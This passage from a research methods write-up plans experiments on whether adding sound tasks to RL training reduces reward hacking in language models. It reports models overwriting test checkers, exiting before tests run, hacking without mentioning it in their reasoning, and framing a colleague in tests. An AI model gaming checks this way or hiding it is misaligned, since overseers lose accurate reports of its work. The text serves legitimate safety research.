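On new tasks with trained flaws, models trained on the two mixtures with the same share hack at similar rates, so the share seems to determine the hacking rate. On held-out exploits, the number of flawed environments seems to determine it instead, because the rates are similar for the two mixtures with eight flawed environments. Both results could be true of the same models if frequent practice is enough for familiar hacks but unfamiliar ones require varied practice.

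Khursheed and colleagues found a split of this kind, though they produced it with character training rather than dilution. The character-trained models still learned to hack coding tasks, but they hacked less than the ordinary model on the written tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*. The team also mixed further training on the written principles into the hacking runs, which is closer to dilution with unrelated tasks, but this didn't reduce hacking.

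Adding sound tasks could make hacks rarer but strengthen reward-seeking, because a model can earn reward in a sound environment by working out what the grader scores highly. Measuring broad misalignment may not show whether the number or the share of hackable environments matters, because every mixture could score zero, as both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models nearly did.

### Which measure to put first

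The primary measure should be the conditional hack rate on new tasks with the trained kinds of flaw, under an ordinary prompt. It should count failed hacks as well as successful ones and divide by all attempts. A program can detect these hacks because the experimenter planted the flaws, and this rate is the most likely to differ between mixtures. The experimenter should choose the primary measure before training starts, because five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have about a 23% chance of producing at least one.

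People should check the test tasks before any model sees them, especially if a language model wrote them. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, reviewers found that 88% of the model-written hackable tasks reliably worked as intended, but only 64% of those meant to be unhackable did.

Tests on held-out exploits come second, with and without a request to hack, because they show whether the model has learned more than the tricks it practised. Tests in other domains come third and need a judge whose error rate has been measured. Tests of reward-seeking come fourth because each comparison requires fine-tuning two more copies of the model. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so a gap of zero in a new model may only mean that the documents didn't work. Tests of broad misalignment can come last and start with two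 models, the one that hacks most and the one trained on the most diluted mixture. The diluted model is worth including because dilution increased misaligned answers in Clarke and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment.

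## Getting hacking to start, and how many runs are needed

If a model trained on a diluted mixture never hacks, the sound tasks may have kept it from learning to, or it may never have tried the hack in an environment that rewards it.

The second explanation is a serious possibility in the most diluted mixtures of the grid. In a 2025 benchmark of interventions built on the `run_tests()` loophole, Qwen3-4B overwrote the checker, or tried to, in about 0.09% of its answers before training. If that rate stayed the same for 320 steps of 256 attempts, we would expect about 74 hacks with 128 hackable environments and no sound ones. With 8 hackable environments out of 2,048, only 320 attempts would be in hackable environments, and there is a 75% chance that none of them would be a hack. Most of these runs would therefore show no hacking even if sound tasks had no effect on the model.

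The same problem occurred without any dilution in one run by Lyu and colleagues. They trained a model with no planted hacks against a judge that was easy to fool. In 76,800 attempts, the model gave only 5 worthless answers of the kinds they studied, and hacking never became common.

A few runs without hacking don't show that hacking is unlikely either. If none of five runs leads to hacking, the true chance of hacking per run could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Getting that limit below 10% takes 29 runs, all without hacking.

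### The UK AI Security Institute's replication

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), faced this problem when they reproduced Anthropic's work on reward hacking with open models. They trained Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) on competitive programming problems. The same three hacks, such as exiting before the tests ran, worked on every problem, so f was 100%.

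The team told the models about the hacks in two ways. In one set of runs, the team described the hacks in plain English in the prompt but asked the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt contained no hints, but the team had first trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described the hacks.

With hints in the prompt, all four models learned to hack in most settings. With documents alone, each Olmo model learned to hack in both of its runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did in either. A configuration error later gave the models the documents and the hints together, and all four then learned to hack.

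The GPT-OSS models probably knew enough to hack, even though they didn't learn to do it. After reading the documents, models mentioned the specific hacks in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% before. But without encouragement they almost never used a hack, so training had little to reinforce. If the team had added sound tasks to these runs, dilution would have seemed to prevent hacking. GPT-OSS 120b also found hacks easily in another team's more varied coding environments, without documents or hints, so one failure is weak evidence about the model in general.

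Golechha and colleagues had to adjust even their successful runs. They switched to harder problems, keeping those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 5% of the time. For the runs with documents alone, they also used larger groups of attempts and let each update raise the probability of a rare response further. Harder problems make hacking easier to start, but they would bias a dilution test if the sound tasks were equally hard. Sound tasks that the model never solves can only delay hacking.

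### What the KL penalty does

Many training recipes include a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from a reference model, usually the one it started as. The model maximizes

average reward − β × KL

where KL is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the model's attempts y. Here π(y) is the probability the model now gives to an attempt, π₀(y) is the probability the reference model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A model that starts making attempts the reference model almost never makes pays a high price.

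Golechha and colleagues put hints in the prompt and tried penalty weights (β) of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four models learned to hack at most of these values, but Olmo 32B learned faster with a weaker penalty. In a follow-up, UK AISI found that the penalty at β = 0.02 made up about 2–3% of the training loss, and cited earlier work in which 1% was enough to limit exploration.

The penalty could make the hackable share look decisive even if sound tasks did nothing else. Suppose the model can't tell hackable tasks from sound ones and its honest success rate stays at s. If training continues until it settles, the final odds of hacking are

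starting odds × e^((f − s)/β)

With a starting hack rate of 0.1%, s = 2% and β = 0.02, the hack rate settles at about 99% when f is 25%, but at only 0.8% when f is 6.25%. Without the penalty, hacking would eventually take over in both cases, because f is above s. GRPO's scaling of rewards weakens the penalty, so its actual effect is smaller than in these figures. A dilution test should still set β to zero or a negligible value, such as the 0.001 that Deng and colleagues used by default.

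The penalty can also make hacks harder to detect. In three pairs of Olmo 32B runs, UK AISI found that models trained with the penalty more often hacked without mentioning the hack in their written reasoning. A judge that relied on this reasoning would miss many of those hacks.

### Ways to plant a hack

Hints in the prompt are the most reliable way to start hacking, but they can easily ruin a dilution test. If only the hackable tasks include the hint, the model can use it to identify them, so every task should include the same hint. The wording also has to stay fixed, because Olmo 7B learned to hack sooner when the prompt encouraged hacking than when the prompt discouraged it.

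Synthetic documents remove the need for a cue in the prompt, but they give little control over how often the model tries the hack. They can also distort tests of generalization. Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120b scored significantly higher on misalignment after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. An experimenter who compared the final model only with the original might attribute to hacking a change that the documents caused.

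Fine-tuning on worked examples of a hack gives the best control. In the experiments with flawed judges, more planted examples reliably made the model try that hack more often. But the examples teach one particular hack. In the runs by Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test after such fine-tuning, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had no examples to copy, always changed the target number. Planting one hack may make a model less likely to look for others, which would lower its score on held-out exploits.

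No single planted rate suits every mixture. If the model hacks in 4% of attempts and that rate doesn't change, the mixture with 8 hackable environments out of 2,048 gives it about 13 rewarded hacks in 320 steps. With no sound tasks, the same model gets about 10 per step, and the line that Lyu and colleagues fitted predicts onset at about step 26. A rate high enough to make the model hack in nearly every mixture would hide an effect of dilution, and so would a rate so low that the diluted mixtures produce almost no hacks to reward.

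The least artificial option is a loophole that the model sometimes finds by itself. Qwen3-4B started with a hack rate of 0.09% and learned the `run_tests()` hack in every unmodified run of the 2025 benchmark, usually within 80 to 100 steps. Using such a loophole avoids the side effects of planting a hack, but hacks are still scarce in diluted mixtures. It also needs a trial run first, because some models, such as the Qwen models EleutherAI trained, learn to hack very slowly, if at all.

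Another option is to train on hackable tasks alone until the model hacks in, say, 5% of attempts, then continue from that checkpoint with each mixture. Each mixture then starts from a model that has learned a hack through reward. This design tests whether sound tasks remove a hack the model has begun to use, but not whether they stop a model from discovering one.

Whichever method they choose, experimenters should plant the hack afresh for each repeat of the grid and start all nine mixtures in that repeat from the same checkpoint. The 33 runs by Lyu and colleagues shared only three starting models, so they provide less independent evidence than 33 separately prepared runs would.

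### Control runs

A positive control is a run in which hacking should appear if the experiment works. The 128-of-128 mixture already provides one, since all its environments are hackable. If the model trained on it doesn't learn to hack, the results for the diluted mixtures can't be interpreted. Llama-3.1-8B would have failed this check in Countdown-Code.

A successful positive control shows that the model can learn the hack, but the diluted run may still have had too little practice to learn it. The experimenter should therefore compare the two runs after the same number of attempts at hackable tasks. A model trained with 8 hackable tasks out of 2,048 makes as many of these attempts in 320 steps as the positive control makes in less than two. If the control isn't hacking by that point either, the lack of hacking in the diluted run is no evidence that sound tasks protect the model.

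A different check by Lyu and colleagues showed that their training set-up could produce hacking within 300 steps. They used a judge designed to accept any answer without the usual box around it, and the model began exploiting this at step 150, after about 300 accepted answers.

The no-hack control uses the same tasks, starting model and number of steps, but with every loophole closed. Golechha and colleagues needed it because their Olmo 7B control became slightly more misaligned even though it couldn't hack. Misalignment in one of their hacking runs rose by a large amount in absolute terms, but the rise was less clearly significant when compared with this control. The grid needs one no-hack control for each value of N, since a larger set of tasks may also change the model.

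More sensitive measurements can help when neither kind of control explains a null result. EleutherAI's method estimates the probability of a hack too rare to observe. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on hacks, uses the copy's reasoning to prompt the original model towards hacking, and corrects for how unlikely that reasoning was. Early in training, the method underestimates the true rate by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate doesn't prove a model is safe. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) proposes an internal measure that predicts hacking before it becomes visible. If such a measure rose during a diluted run, that would suggest the sound tasks had only delayed hacking.

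### How much repeated runs differ

Two runs with the same settings can differ because the model's attempts are sampled randomly during training. A random seed is the number that fixes this sampling, and researchers repeat a run with several seeds to see how much the result depends on chance.

The largest set of repeats comes from SimHack, for which Deng and colleagues did 325 runs with 33 recipes. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of all attempts hacked. For eight recipes, they had ten runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, and they repeatedly split those runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average.

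The simulator came closer, with an average error of 11.3%. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It draws simulated attempts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for every problem using influences estimated from real runs.

These averages understate the error because they include the recipe with a learning rate of 0.00003, in which apparently no run reached onset, so both methods have an error of zero on it. Without that recipe, the errors rise to 26.9% for five real runs and 12.9% for the simulator. However, the comparison overstates the error of five real runs, because the five runs they were used to predict were just as noisy. Their typical error against the true median is probably nearer 19%. Task order affected the spread as well as the onset. The two groups differed by 45% when the problems the model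 hacked most came last, but by only 9% when the easiest problems came first.

We can use these figures to estimate how many seeds a dilution test needs. They suggest that the logarithm of the onset step has a standard deviation σ of about 0.45 between seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one mixture delays onset by a factor r, with the usual 5% significance level, each mixture needs about

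n = 15.7 × σ² / (ln r)²

runs. That is about 7 for a doubling, 20 for a delay of 50% and 60 for a delay of 25%. The full grid does better, because all 45 runs help to estimate the effect of N. With five seeds per mixture, it could detect a delay of about 26% for each fourfold increase in N. Both estimates assume that every run reaches onset and that the spread is the same in all mixtures.

Verma (2026) makes a similar calculation for final scores in *What Broke & Why*. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across seeds, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 seeds per setting, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes about 99.

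Final hack rates often vary much more than that. In the 2025 benchmark, each intervention had three runs, and most runs either showed no hacking or reached a hack rate of 40–60%. One intervention averaged 15% because one of its three runs learned to hack, so none of the runs had a rate near the average. A single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the later paper on this work, also lists variability between runs as a challenge.

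When each run's outcome is all or nothing, five seeds per condition can reveal only a large difference. If all five undiluted runs lead to hacking, the difference is significant only if at most one of the five diluted runs does too (p = 0.048). If two do, p is 0.17.

Runs that all learn to hack may still differ in other ways. Golechha and colleagues' two Olmo 7B runs with documents alone both learned to hack, but one model framed a colleague in 65% of tests and the other in 39%. One Olmo 32B run with hints learned to hack and later stopped. In some longer runs, the reward collapsed to almost nothing before the model learned to hack again. The final hack rate can therefore depend on when training ends.

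### Runs that never reach onset

If a run ends at step 320 without hacking, we know only that onset would have come later, if at all. Statisticians call such a run censored. Suppose that of five diluted runs with different seeds, two reach onset (at steps 180 and 260), one crashes at step 200 because of a hardware fault, and two finish all 320 steps without hacking.

Averaging only the two observed onsets gives 220 steps, which is too early because it leaves out the three runs that ended without hacking. Counting the last step as the onset for those three runs gives an average of 256, which is still too early. A survival curve uses the data from all five runs. At each onset, we multiply the estimated share of runs without hacking by the fraction of the remaining runs that didn't start hacking at that step.

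| Step | Runs remaining just before | Event | Estimated share without hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 5 | One reaches onset | 4/5 = 80% |
| 200 | 4 | One crashes | 80% |
| 260 | 3 | One reaches onset | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 320 | 2 | Training ends | 53% |

The curve never falls to 50%, so the median onset is later than step 320. The crashed run counts until step 200 and then drops out, which is valid only if the crash was unrelated to hacking. If runs crash because the model has started to hack, dropping them makes dilution look safer than it is.

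A log-rank test can compare the survival curves of two mixtures, and the survival model that Lyu and colleagues used can estimate the effects of H and N across the grid. If a diluted mixture's curve keeps falling, dilution has probably only delayed hacking, whereas a long flat stretch suggests that some runs may never hack. Five seeds and 320 steps will rarely be enough to tell these cases apart, so the diluted runs need to be longer.

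A censored run can be very close to onset, like the one in which Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday". Dropping that run would have removed the rarest word from the data and made rare hacks appear to start sooner than they did.

### What the grid would cost

The SimHack runs used about 9,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or about 28 per run. At that average, nine mixtures with five seeds each would take about 1,250 GPU-hours. This estimate is rough because the runs differed widely in model size and length. A step with Qwen3-4B took about 0.25 GPU-hours, more than four times as much as with Qwen3-0.6B. The table applies each model's GPU-hours per step to the three training budgets for the grid.

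| Length of each run | Total steps, 45 runs | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 steps | 14,400 | 800 GPU-hours | 3,700 GPU-hours |
| 10 passes | 25,200 | 1,400 GPU-hours | 6,400 GPU-hours |
| 5,120 hackable episodes | 44,100 | 2,500 GPU-hours | 11,200 GPU-hours |

Five no-hack controls for each value of N would increase the first two rows by a third. Short answers can greatly reduce the GPU time the experiment needs. Lyu and colleagues' main runs averaged 4.8 hours on a single newer GPU, and their whole study used about 242 GPU-hours. Runs in which a hack took over needed only 2.7 hours because the worthless answers were short, while the others took 5.5 to 7 hours. Diluted runs that avoid hacking will therefore tend to take longer than the positive control suggests.

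These figures are a poor guide to the compute that large models would need. Deng and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights, turned off the models' reasoning and limited each answer to 1,536 tokens. If compute grows in proportion to model size and answer length, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes ten times as much would need about 80 times the compute of Qwen3-4B. The version of the grid that needs the least compute would then take roughly 290,000 GPU-hours. Agents that use tools also need time to run programs and set up fresh environments, and a language model judge needs additional compute. None of these estimates includes the trial runs needed to get hacking started.

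### What to fix before training

The onset threshold has to use the conditional hack rate. With a hackable share of 6.25%, a model that hacked every flawed task and no others would stay far below SimHack's threshold of half of all attempts. One workable rule is to count onset once the conditional hack rate on the test tasks is at least 10 percentage points above its starting level at two successive checks. Requiring two checks keeps a single chance result from counting as onset. The analysis should also report results for a lower and a higher threshold. Lyu and colleagues varied theirs from 2.5 to 10 points and found that exposure still predicted hacking best.

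The stopping rule should set the length of each run and the number of seeds. Stopping a diluted run early because no hacking has appeared would bias the results in favour of dilution, since hacking may start late. Adding seeds until a result becomes significant makes false positives more likely. An experimenter who tests five times as the seeds accumulate, each time at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. The rule should also specify how to handle crashed runs and require the positive control to reach onset before the diluted runs begin.

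The primary measure is the conditional hack rate on new tasks. The experimenter has to choose whether to compare it across mixtures after the same number of steps or the same number of hackable episodes. Choosing after seeing the results would let the experimenter pick the comparison that supports the view of dilution they prefer.

Finally, the experimenter has to decide the smallest delay in onset that would matter in practice. Suppose the threshold is a 50% delay for a fourfold increase in N, measured in hackable episodes. If the confidence interval runs from no delay to a 20% delay, the experiment supports the claim that sound tasks do little beyond slowing exposure to hackable ones. If the interval runs from no delay to a threefold delay, the result is still not statistically significant, but a large benefit from dilution remains possible, so the experiment needs more runs.
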